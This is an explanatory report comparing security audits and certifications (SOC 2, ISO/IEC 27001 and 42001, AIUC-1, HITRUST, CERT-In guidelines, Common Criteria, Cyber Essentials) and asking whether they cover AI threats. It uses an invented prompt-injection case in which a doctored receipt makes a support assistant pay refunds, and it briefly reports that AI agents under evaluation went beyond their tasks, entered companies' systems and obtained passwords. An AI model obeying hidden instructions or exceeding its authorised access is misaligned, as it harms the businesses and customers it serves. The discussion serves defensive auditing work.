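Four documents come up most often when companies buy AI services. They are based on SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), a type of report from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and on two international standards for management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to handle a subject.

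| Document | What the outside examiner judges | Period |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Whether the supplier describes its system fairly and has designed suitable controls | One date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The same, and whether the controls operated effectively | Commonly three to twelve months |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Whether the organisation's management of information security meets the standard | Usually three years, with yearly checks |
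| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the organisation's management of AI meets the standard | Usually three years, with yearly checks |

A supplier's management largely determines what its SOC 2 report covers. It writes the description of the system, designs the controls and chooses which subjects the report addresses. Security is always included, and Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* lists the optional subjects as availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The auditor then tests the controls against the AICPA's criteria for the chosen subjects. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor might sample employees who left during the period and check how soon the company closed their accounts.

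The choice of subjects could determine whether a report on the invented assistant covers wrongly paid refunds. A report on processing integrity could cover them, because that subject concerns whether a system's processing is valid, accurate and authorised. A report on security alone might leave them out.

A threat enters a SOC 2 examination mainly through the supplier's own risk assessment, because the criteria require the supplier to identify and respond to risks to its objectives. An auditor may object to a poor assessment, but the security consultant Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2's scope does not include risks specific to AI agents (systems that take actions with tools), such as prompt injection. The invented company could therefore get a clean Type 2 report on its ten controls for a full year even if the doctored receipt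 worked every time during that year.

A Type 2 report can still reveal failures that no published list would show. For example, an auditor who sampled requests from all of Anthropic's users would probably have found that its weapons filters were not running on contractors' traffic, because one contractor's request would have been enough. This would have worked only if the auditor counted contractors as users, so a report's scope deserves as much attention as its conclusion. *The Delve Scandal*, an article by the law firm Jackson Lewis on Mondaq, advises customers to ask whether a report covers or excludes the services they depend on, and what has changed since the testing. If the support company rents its model, its report may well exclude the developer.

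ISO/IEC 27001 puts the steps in a better order, because an organisation can consider threats before it chooses any controls. It must first assess its information security risks, then decide how to treat them, and then compare its chosen controls with 93 reference controls in an annex, in case it has overlooked a necessary one. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, why the organisation included them, whether it has implemented them, and why it left out any control in the annex.

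However, the organisation carries out that first step itself. The certifier checks that the organisation has a consistent method and follows it, but doesn't build a separate threat model to compare with the organisation's own. The Statement of Applicability also lists controls, not threats, so a reader would see if the invented company had left out a reference control, and why, but not if it had never thought of poisoning. None of the 93 reference controls mentions poisoned training data or prompt injection by name. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying individual products, can start from a written statement of threats instead.

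ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It also requires them to assess how their AI systems could affect people and society. The organisation again identifies threats through its own assessments. The certificate covers the management of AI and doesn't measure how well a model resists attack. Suppose the invented company tests its assistant and finds that it obeys one hidden instruction in twenty. If the company records the risk, gives it an owner, and accepts it under a reasonable procedure, it may still deserve its certificate. The procedure is useful because someone now knows about the weakness and has to review it. But the certificate doesn't prove to a customer that the assistant resists hidden instructions.

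### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Everything so far assumes that the auditor did the work. Suppliers usually choose and pay their own auditors, and many customers want only to see that a report exists, so a supplier has some reason to prefer an easy examination.

Dozens of software companies now sell tools that collect audit evidence automatically. The accountants interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy welcomed the tools, because auditors who can take data directly from a client's systems no longer depend on dozens of screenshots. They worried about the companies' marketing, which promises results in weeks or even hours, and about the networks of small accounting firms that some of the companies send clients to. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said of some template reports: "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". These accountants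 compete with the cheaper firms, so they have a stake in the complaint, but customers can check it by comparing reports.

In March 2026, an anonymous writer claiming to be a former client of Delve, an American start-up that automates compliance work, made a much more serious accusation. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the writer alleged that Delve generated fake compliance reports and that its "US-based auditors" were shells for dubious foreign certification mills. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the charge as fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which audit firms then rubber-stamped. Corporate Compliance Insights adds allegations of invented board minutes and risk assessments pre-filled with default entries, and stresses that all of this is unproven.

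Delve denies the allegations. In Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, Delve's founders say they believe an attacker bought the service under false pretences, took internal data and used it for a smear campaign. They say the posts mix fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context, and that every compliance platform uses policy templates. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard". He apologised to customers and offered them free new audits and penetration tests, with a new network of auditors. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, parted ways with it.

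The defence of templates is reasonable for policies, because most companies need similar rules about passwords. Default risk assessments would be more serious, if that allegation is true, because SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 both rely on the risk assessment to identify threats. With default entries, an assistant that reads strangers' documents and pays refunds could have the same listed risks as a payroll service. Jackson Lewis suspects that the alleged practices are not the norm, but says nobody can tell how widespread they are.

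The AICPA has since tightened its checks on accounting firms, which review one another's work. In May 2026 it told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, when a firm's timelines look unreasonable, a reviewer may pick several examinations, often about five, and compare their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical because the firm did not respond to each client's own risks, the work does not meet professional standards. This check could catch copied paperwork, but a risk assessment written for one client can still omit a threat.

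### AIUC-1

Some newer schemes refer explicitly to threats to AI. AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, launched in 2025 by a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC maps its more than 50 controls to threats in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and in a list of the main risks to AI agents from the software security organisation OWASP. The certification addresses prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents, so the doctored receipt would at least fall within its scope.

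AIUC-1 also includes attacks on the system. An outside auditor reviews the evidence once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry, describes the quarterly tests as red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. For an agent, these tests are much better evidence than a policy about prompt injection. Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, says the two kinds of certificate are complementary, and that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk management while AIUC-1 deals with technical security. Schellman sells audits for both, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the division matches what each scheme examines.

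Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier still decides which agent to certify and which tools and data flows to include. If the invented company left out the refund tool, the testers might find that the model follows a hidden instruction, but not that it can then pay out money. Zeltser advises customers to find out which tools and model versions the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He adds that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society parts of the scheme.

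His larger concern is that AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that the company aimed to build all of this together. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more agents pass, much as credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis earned fees from the companies whose debt they rated.

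AIUC's founders reply that insurance creates the opposite incentive, since AIUC would lose money if the agents it certified caused losses. This does distinguish AIUC from the rating agencies, which did not insure the debt they rated. But an insurer loses only what its policies pay. If a certified agent leaks a customer's records and the policy excludes or caps that loss, somebody else bears the rest. The incentive is also absent when a supplier takes the certificate without the insurance. And an insurer can accept a risky supplier and charge it more, in which case the supplier's customers would see the same certificate and wouldn't know about the higher price.

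Other organisations' involvement offers only limited reassurance. The Cloud Security Alliance is a technical contributor to AIUC-1, so its listing of the certificates isn't an independent endorsement. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA is developing an assurance certification for AI systems and agents with AIUC. The certification is now in a pilot, and the AICPA expects to launch it fully in early 2027. That might bring this kind of audit under accountants' independence rules, but AIUC would still be a partner in the scheme.

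### Counting threats in a register

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security and is best known in health care, addresses missing threats more directly. Under one of its requirements for AI systems, an organisation must identify the relevant threats before it deploys a new model, at least twice a year afterwards, and whenever a security incident occurs. It must record each threat in a register, with a description and the parts of the system it affects. The requirement gives poisoning and prompt injection as examples, so an assessor would have good reason to question a register that contained neither.

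HITRUST also suggests measuring performance by the percentage of an organisation's AI threats that are documented correctly in its register. An organisation can calculate this percentage for the threats it has identified, but a claim of coverage depends on the percentage of all the threats the system faces, and nobody knows how many there are. Suppose the invented company identifies five of its six threats and overlooks the customer who extracts another customer's data. If it documents all five correctly, it scores 100 per cent, although its register contains only five-sixths of the threats. It could also raise a poor score by identifying fewer threats.

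One of the example tests, in which assessors sample the register to confirm that the organisation has identified and documented all its AI threats, has a similar flaw. The sample may reveal poorly described entries, but it can't reveal threats missing from the register. In financial auditing, AS 2201 lists "existence" and "completeness" as separate things to check. An auditor tests whether recorded sales took place by picking entries from the books and looking for the delivery notes, and tests whether the books are complete by working from delivery notes to entries. An assessor could test the register for completeness in the same way, by starting from past incidents, a public catalogue of attacks or a diagram of the system and checking whether each relevant item appears in the register.

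The Cloud Security Alliance has a wider scheme for AI suppliers, based on a large matrix of controls. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends that developers have an independent assessment at least once a year, planned around the areas of greatest risk. The plan uses an inventory of risks that includes data breaches and adversarial attacks, and it should allow for extra assessments when a new model goes into use. This is sensible, since a test of the old model may provide little evidence about the new one. As with ISO/IEC 27001, though, the audit plan depends on an inventory that the organisation may have drawn up itself.

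### India's audit guidelines

On 4 November 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, published 107 pages of guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems. An organisation first places each system in one of four tiers, from low to critical risk. According to Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), the organisation scores the system from one to four on eight factors, including how serious the harm could be, how autonomous the system is, how sensitive its data is and how easily people can reverse the damage.

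These scores measure inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls, so CERT-In doesn't let an organisation place a system in a lower tier, and get a lighter audit, merely because it has many controls. Missing information doesn't by itself justify a low score either. Some features can raise the tier whatever the total score, such as privileged access to live systems or the lack of a reliable way to stop the AI.

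Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* reports that low-risk systems need only a self-assessment or basic internal review, while systems in the three higher tiers need an independent audit by a firm on CERT-In's approved list. Critical systems also need continuous monitoring and a red-team exercise every year. For agents, auditors must check for prompt injection and tool misuse.

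The weak point is that organisations rate their own systems. Auditors must check the rating, and theirs prevails if it is higher. But an outside auditor may never see a system that its owner rates as low-risk, as Subimal Bhattacharjee points out in The Quint's *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*. The invented company might consider its refunds small and easy to reverse, and rate its assistant as low-risk. If it had never thought of prompt injection, it would probably underestimate both the possible harm and the number of people who could cause it. That oversight would then leave the system without the outside auditor most likely to notice that the threat was missing from the company's list. Bhattacharjee recommends that CERT-In publish sample ratings and carry out random checks.

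The guidelines also have little legal force of their own. Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* reports that they bind only the auditors on CERT-In's list, not the companies that build AI, and specify no start date or penalty. CERT-In has firmer rules for auditors. Its general audit policy of July 2025, summarised in Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence*, says an auditor's payment must not depend on the outcome of the audit. This removes the most direct incentive to pass a client, although an auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year.

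Events shortly before the guidelines appeared showed why ordinary audits remain worthwhile for AI security. In October 2026, CERT-In disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had gone beyond their tasks and entered Indian companies' systems. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* reports that in one case the agents obtained important passwords that a company had stored as plain text, a weakness an ordinary audit could find. According to Bhattacharjee, the victims learned of the intrusions only because the model developers disclosed them. Organisations must report such incidents within six hours of noticing them, so he argues that audits should test detection first. An auditor could stage a harmless intrusion and time the company's response, which would provide evidence about a threat as well as about a control.

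## Does product certification that starts from threats do better?

Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, covers products such as firewalls, smartcards and operating systems. To get a certificate, a vendor has to list the threats to its product and show how it addresses each one. An accredited laboratory checks this account against the product, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the certificate. The vendor's account also becomes public, so customers can read the list of threats, which they can't do with a management certificate alone.

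Evaluations for this kind of certification take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026). Patel used to carry them out at an accredited American laboratory.

### From a threat to a requirement

The vendor's account is called the Security Target. Hikvision (2018), a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, wrote a fairly short one for two series of network cameras. The *Hikvision Network Camera Series Certification Report* (2018) by SERTIT, Norway's certification authority, dates the certificate from September 2018 to September 2023. Hikvision still uses the method, and TrustCB's *EUCC Certification Report Hikvision Network Camera Series iDS-2CD7x V5.9.22* (2026) covers a later series under the European Union's version of the scheme.

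Hikvision first limits the laboratory's evaluation to named camera models running one version of the firmware, with e-mail, FTP, unencrypted web access and several other services turned off. It then describes the security problem under three headings.

- **Threats** are the attacks that the product or its surroundings must deal with. Hikvision lists five: access without permission, theft of login details in transit, manipulation of video, interruption of the camera, and tampered updates. It assumes that the attackers have only "Basic" expertise.
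- **Policies** are security rules that the customer's organisation imposes. Hikvision lists none.
- **Assumptions** are conditions that the vendor takes for granted about the surroundings. Hikvision lists two: the camera's users are trustworthy, and no attacker can connect a device to its local network.

The objectives come next and state what the solution must achieve. Hikvision sets seven for the camera and three for its surroundings, and the customer must meet those three. Functional requirements then turn the camera's objectives into precise behaviour that a laboratory can test. Finally, a rationale must show that the objectives address every threat and that the requirements achieve the objectives. The links run in both directions, so a reader can spot a requirement that serves no objective as easily as a threat that nothing addresses.

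The threat of tampered updates shows how the parts fit together:

| Part of the Security Target | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | An attacker supplies a compromised update that undermines the camera's security |
| Objective for the camera | The camera checks that each firmware image is intact and authentic, and accepts only valid ones |
| Functional requirement | Only the administrator can start an update, and the camera verifies a digital signature (2,048-bit RSA with SHA-512) before installing it |

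A laboratory can test the requirement in the last row by altering a firmware file and trying to install it. Hikvision wrote this requirement itself, as the rules allow, instead of taking it from the standard catalogue.

The result is much closer to a claim of coverage than a list of controls would be, because it also includes the threats and the links. In Anthropic's ASL-3 report, readers had to infer most of those links. But even this careful trace follows only one path. The signature proves that someone with Hikvision's signing key approved the file, so it would not stop someone who had stolen the key or a dishonest engineer who was allowed to use it. Hikvision's description of the threat includes neither case.

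### What an assurance level measures

SERTIT certified the cameras at Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) 2, with an extra requirement about handling reports of flaws. The seven levels measure how thoroughly the laboratory examines the product and the vendor's development process. According to the official description that jim (2002) quoted on a cryptography mailing list, evaluators at EAL4 analyse the low-level design and part of the implementation, and search independently for vulnerabilities. At EAL7, key parts of the system need a mathematical proof.

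A product's evaluation assurance level (EAL) doesn't indicate what the product does. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro imagines a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. A vendor could get an EAL4 certificate for software that reliably paints it red.

The level also doesn't measure how strong an attack the product can withstand. The vulnerability analysis, one part of the evaluation, does consider the attacker's ability. But when a product follows a Protection Profile, a ready-made set of requirements for its category, Patel finds that this analysis is narrower than buyers imagine. The evaluators search public sources for known flaws and then test whatever the search suggests, assuming an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. They have no set procedure for finding unknown flaws, so a lot depends on their skill, curiosity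 and remaining time. Researchers defeated one certified PIN-entry device by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line.

The laboratories do catch some false claims. Patel describes two kinds of problem that an auditor who only reads the vendor's documents would miss. Evaluators offer a device one encryption method at a time and find that it supports only nine of the twelve listed in its Security Target, or they build a deliberately broken security certificate and the device accepts it.

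### How assumptions remove threats

A rationale can be complete and still mislead, because it only has to address the listed threats under the stated assumptions, and the vendor usually chooses both. Patel writes that the scope often comes from marketing pressure, or from a consultant looking for the smallest claim that can get a certificate. Certifiers sometimes push back. The revision history of one published Security Target shows that the vendor widened the boundary to satisfy them.

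Hikvision's assumption about the local network excludes many of the attackers a camera's owner might worry about. In *sec-certs*, a study from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) infer that the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. That inference may be too strong, since the functional requirements include encrypted connections and a lockout after repeated failed logins, both of which work over the network. But Hikvision's assumption gave the laboratory little reason to examine what an intruder on the local network could do.

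Other threats go uncovered in ways that are harder to see. Hikvision lists interruption of the camera as a threat, but none of its seven objectives for the camera concerns availability. Instead, an objective for the camera's surroundings calls for protection against internal attacks of this kind. The threat therefore seems to be covered, but the customer has to provide the protection. The login lockout also resets if somebody switches the camera off and on again. Hikvision dismisses this because it assumes that attackers can't reach the camera physically, but it states this assumption in a note and leaves it out of its list of assumptions.

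The best-known case is Windows 2000, which received an EAL4 certificate in 2002. Microsoft had the system evaluated against a Protection Profile meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection from "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. The profile excludes determined attackers. Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, took this to mean that owners shouldn't connect the computer to the internet, use e-mail, or install software from any developer they don't trust completely. The weak threat list came from the profile, so a threat list can be inadequate even when the vendor doesn't write it.

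Shapiro conceded that this profile was the most complete then standardised for operating systems, and that commercial Unix-like systems were no better. But his essay overstates how shallow EAL4 is. He claims that evaluators didn't have to examine the software at all, but under the official description they examine a "subset of the implementation". Shapiro was also developing another operating system, which he expected to reach EAL7.

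Defenders of the scheme reply that critics fault it for failing to deliver something it never promised. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people often overstate what Common Criteria and an EAL imply about a product's security. Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, says in Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* that certification promises that the product meets the criteria the vendor claimed, within the defined scope. SERTIT states on the camera's certificate that it is not an endorsement and that users must check for vulnerabilities discovered later.

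This is a good answer to anyone who calls the camera's certificate false. The certification also has an advantage over most audit reports, because customers can quickly judge whether Hikvision's two listed assumptions hold in a particular building, but this helps only those who read past the word "certified".

### Flaws in what the certificate covered

The defenders' answer is weaker when a product fails at what the laboratory examined. This has happened several times with cryptographic hardware, whose main purpose is to keep a key secret.

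In the ROCA case, disclosed in 2017, a software library in chips made by the German company Infineon generated RSA keys so poorly that attackers could work out some private keys. Estonia's identity documents used such chips. TPM-Fail and Minerva, both from 2019, were timing attacks, which used the time a device took to sign data to learn about its key. TPM-Fail affected a certified security chip for computers, and Minerva affected a certified smartcard.

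Janovsky and colleagues describe how the Minerva flaw probably arose. The smartcard relied on a cryptographic library that had its own certificate. The library's Security Target described two sets of functions, one secure and one fast, and disclosed that the fast set had no protection against certain attacks that measure a device while it computes. The card probably used the fast set by mistake, which left it vulnerable even though both products were certified. A reader who had compared the two products' documents would have known to ask which set the card used.

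The flaw behind the 2024 EUCLEAK attack went undetected the longest. In a comment on Schneier's *yubikey side channel attack* (2024), a reader quotes the researchers' estimate that the flaw had existed in Infineon's security chips for more than 14 years. In that time, the chips and the vulnerable part of the library had gone through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, each at one of the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis.

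Better tracing would not have prevented any of this. A Security Target can correctly link the threat "an attacker learns the signing key" to a requirement that the chip protect the key. The flaw is in how the chip carries out the calculation, and evaluators find it only if they think of the right measurement. Repeating the evaluation doesn't help much either, because 80 evaluations that apply the same known techniques to the same library are likely to miss the same flaw.

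### The Masaryk figures

These cases don't show how common such failures are. To find out, Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official Common Criteria portal. Their program compared each product's name, vendor and version with entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's list of publicly known flaws. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89 per cent correct. The team left smartcards out of most of the analysis because that industry seldom reports flaws to the database.

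The program found known vulnerabilities for 88 active and 274 archived certificates. These counts are probably too low, because it could link only 684 certificates to any product in the database. About 41 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public before the product's certification date and the rest afterwards.

The 59 per cent figure depends heavily on how long each product was on sale before and after its certification, so it doesn't measure the share of flaws that evaluators missed. Suppose people find flaws in a product at a steady rate, and the product is on sale for two years before certification and three years after. Then they will find 60 per cent of the flaws after certification, however good the laboratory was. Some of the attacks may also use techniques that nobody knew at the time of the evaluation. And the program ignored the limits of each evaluation, so it counted flaws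 in features that the laboratory never agreed to examine. The researchers defend this choice as matching what users expect, which is reasonable for measuring users' risk but not for judging the laboratories.

The study did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, which would have given better evidence of whether certification works. It did find that the most common types of weakness in the certified products were much the same as in open-source software.

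The 41 per cent is in some ways more awkward for the laboratories, because evaluators are supposed to search for flaws that are already public. Some of these flaws may have been out of scope, and vendors may have fixed others before the evaluation. But one vendor took until three years after certification to release an update for three vulnerabilities that were public before it. Other vendors argued in non-public reports that newly discovered flaws were out of scope.

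The researchers also tested whether products with higher EALs had fewer or milder vulnerabilities. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two rankings have no consistent relationship. The correlation between the EAL and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, and the correlation between the EAL and their average severity was −0.28. More deeply evaluated products therefore tended to have somewhat less severe vulnerabilities, but not noticeably fewer. The relationship with severity is modest, accounting for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the severity ranking ($0.28^2 \approx 0.08$). It may also reflect the kinds of product that vendors submit at each level.

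### Writing a Security Target for a trained model

A certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* specifies Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and a single numbered hotfix, so a customer who installed the next security patch was no longer running the certified version. Patel considers this a general dilemma for users, who must either patch and leave the certified version or keep running code with a known flaw. Vendors can extend a certificate to cover small changes, but attackers usually move faster than certifiers.

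The problem is worse for trained models, because every round of fine-tuning changes the weights and so creates a new version. The invented support company fine-tunes its assistant only occasionally, but if it rents the model, the developer may change the model too. A cloud customer also has no separate configuration to keep fixed, because the vendor runs a single fleet of machines and changes it continuously.

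The second difficulty is deciding what to require. Patel points out that Common Criteria relies on lists. A firewall, for example, supports certain encryption methods and rejects others, and the laboratory tests them one by one. A trained model has no such list, because nobody wrote a full specification of how it responds to every input, and its typical failures have to be discovered. Patel says it isn't clear what to assert in a functional requirement for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Early work addresses how to keep certification evidence current as a learning system changes, but what to claim and how to check it remain open questions.

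Vendors can avoid both difficulties by leaving the model out of the evaluation. Hikvision excluded its cameras' face detection and intrusion detection, functions that often rely on trained models, by classing them as unrelated to security. A burglar who evaded the intrusion detection would have defeated the camera's purpose without breaking any certified function.

The invented company would face the same temptation if it wrote a Security Target for its assistant. It could easily state the threat of a doctored receipt with a hidden refund instruction, and it could deal with that threat in at least three ways.

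1. **Assume it away.** The company could write that customers upload only documents free of instructions to the assistant. The rationale would then be complete, and the fraudster's receipt would still work.
2. **Put the requirement on the model.** The company could define its own requirement, as Hikvision did for updates, that the model must not follow instructions in uploaded documents. This addresses the threat directly, but there are endless ways to phrase an instruction, and a laboratory could try only some of them. The results might also not hold after the next fine-tuning.
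3. **Put the requirement on the software around the model.** The payment system could hold larger refunds until an employee approves them, whatever the model asks for. A laboratory could test this much as it tests a firewall rule, and the result would survive a change of weights as long as the payment system stayed the same.

The third version is the only one a laboratory could check thoroughly with its existing methods. Under it, the fraudster could still collect small refunds, and an employee might approve a large one after seeing the same doctored receipt.

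## Do organisations that follow control lists suffer fewer successful attacks?

A company that has never written a threat model may still be safer if it follows a list of controls, because the people who wrote the list may already have studied the attacks. Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme launched in 2014, grew out of such a study. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says its forerunner investigated attacks on several large organisations and found that one or more of five controls would have stopped them from progressing. The five are firewalls, secure configuration (such as changing default passwords), user access control, malware protection and prompt security updates. If most attackers use similar techniques, a firm with these controls should suffer fewer successful attacks, even if nobody there knows which threat each control addresses.

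### Testing the five controls on paper

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, examined a random sample of 200 of the 10,488 software flaws that a public database recorded over two years. The team then reviewed the networks of four small and medium-sized firms, including a web developer and a hotel business, and found that 137 of the flaws affected at least one firm. Two researchers separately judged whether the five controls would deal with each flaw. They concluded that the controls would fully mitigate 95 of the 137 (69.3 per cent), partly mitigate 40 and do nothing about two.

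The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), overstates this result by citing it as evidence that the controls "stop up to 99%" of vulnerabilities that originate on the internet. That figure counts partly mitigated flaws as well as fully mitigated ones. For 38 of the 40 partly mitigated flaws, the firm would have stayed exposed until the product's maker released a fix.

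A larger problem is that attackers don't pick flaws at random. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) cites research suggesting that attackers only ever exploit about 5 per cent of flaws. If that holds for this sample, they would have used about seven of the 137, and we can learn little about those seven from the percentages. The paper also calls the four firms hypothetical, but the Lancaster team studied real ones. Their protection was hypothetical, because the team assumed that firms followed the guidelines almost perfectly. The team also left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks.

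Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, studied attacks that had succeeded. A security company gave them reports on 50 incidents, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of those 45, they drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that together led to the breach, and marked where a control could have interrupted it. The five Cyber Essentials controls alone would have been enough at the earliest point of the attack in 25 of the 45 cases. Over the whole first phase, they would have been enough in 17, and the other 28 also needed measures from outside the scheme, such as staff education or logging.

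Security updates were relevant in only 19 of these incidents, whereas the Lancaster team had found them the most useful of the five controls. The results probably differ because the Lancaster team's sample consisted of software flaws, which updates are meant to fix, while many of the real incidents began with phishing, and updates don't stop employees from answering fraudulent emails.

Badva and colleagues knew how each attack had unfolded when they judged which control would have stopped it, so they may have overestimated the controls. But their sample includes no attacks that a control stopped, so it misses some of the controls' successes.

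### Insurance claims by certified firms

Insurance claims are closer to what a customer cares about, because they record losses at real firms. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) put small and medium-sized firms with Cyber Essentials at 60 per cent less likely to claim. DSIT's evaluation cites 80 per cent fewer claims, based on 2022 data. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) put the figure at 92 per cent by September 2024, but IASME runs the scheme, so it was reporting on its own certificate. The UK government used the same number in a published speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, and repeated it with the words "proving it works" in a 2026 press release.

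The figures are encouraging, but they don't prove that following control lists reduces successful attacks. One strength of the 80 per cent figure is that it compares certified firms with uncertified holders of the same insurance policy. However, most firms choose whether to seek a certificate, and DSIT itself warns that certified organisations "may be more predisposed to being cyber secure".

Certified firms could make far fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each year 1 per cent of well-run firms and 5 per cent of badly run firms make a claim, whether or not they are certified. If 90 per cent of certified firms are well run, their claim rate is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$ per cent. If only 40 per cent of uncertified firms are well run, theirs is 3.4 per cent. The certified firms' claim rate is then 59 per cent lower, almost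 exactly the 2022 figure.

This kind of selection could explain the whole 92 per cent gap only if badly run firms were at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as well-run ones ($1/0.08$). That seems unlikely, so the controls probably account for some of the gap. Firms that had little choice about certification could provide better evidence. In DSIT's survey, 35 per cent of certified firms said they first got the certificate mainly because government contracts required it. Comparing those firms' claims before and after certification would remove much of the difference in management.

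Other problems affect the size of the gap:

- Many uncertified firms have the controls anyway. Computer Weekly reports that only 3 per cent of businesses and charities said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, while 22 per cent of businesses said they had controls in all five areas. This makes the controls look less useful than they are.
- Small numbers of claims produce unstable percentages. If uncertified firms made 25 claims and an equal number of certified firms made two, the gap would be 92 per cent. Two more claims would cut it to 84.
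- Insurers see only their own customers, and only the losses that those customers report.

Surveys include firms without insurance, but they miss breaches that nobody noticed. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), 43 per cent of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, down from 50 per cent in 2024. The fall was mainly because fewer micro and small businesses identified phishing attacks. They may have received fewer, or they may have spotted fewer. Good controls may raise the number of reported attacks, since 64 per cent of certified firms told DSIT that the scheme helped them identify common attacks.

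### Insurers' studies of single controls

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities, that related security measures at real organisations to real incidents. One of the most detailed came from the insurance broker Marsh, which matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. For each control, the table gives the probability of a claim among firms that said they lacked it, divided by the probability among firms that said they had it.

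| Control | Ratio in Marsh's data |
|---|---|
| Hardening, which means removing unneeded ways into a system | 5.58 |
| Management of privileged accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor login | 1.44 |

Across the 18 studies, the best predictor of incidents was an organisation's attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can reach, and the second best was how quickly the organisation installed security updates. The insurer Coalition found that customers running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

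The low score for multi-factor login is surprising, because Microsoft found that multi-factor login reduced the risk of compromise for an individual account by 99 per cent. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies lose some of this benefit by applying it inconsistently. In an invented example, attackers try each of a company's 1,000 accounts once. They succeed 1 per cent of the time against a password alone and 0.01 per cent of the time against multi-factor login. If every account has multi-factor login, the chance that at least one is compromised is $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 10 per cent. If 50 accounts lack it, the chance rises to about 45 per cent. Most companies with such gaps would still answer "yes" to a questionnaire item about multi-factor login.

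Another possible explanation is that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. Marsh also tested each control separately, so a ratio may reflect other differences between the firms. In a study of ransomware victims by the security firms Arete and Cyentia, for example, 69 per cent of victims with multi-factor login paid the ransom, against 81 per cent of those without it, although a login method does nothing to restore locked files. Presumably the firms that had it were also better prepared in other ways. The same study found that having backups made no statistical difference to whether victims paid, but that victims who were able to recover paid less often. A list that records only whether a firm has backups doesn't show whether it can recover.

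Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and they found no evidence to justify requiring specific controls. This counts against lists of yes-or-no entries, but their review also includes a result that favours lists. In a survey of Israeli firms by Gandal and colleagues, six easy measures, including updates, a password policy and two-factor login, were associated with a drop in the share of firms suffering attacks from 80 to 42 per cent. The firms self-reported both their controls and the attacks.

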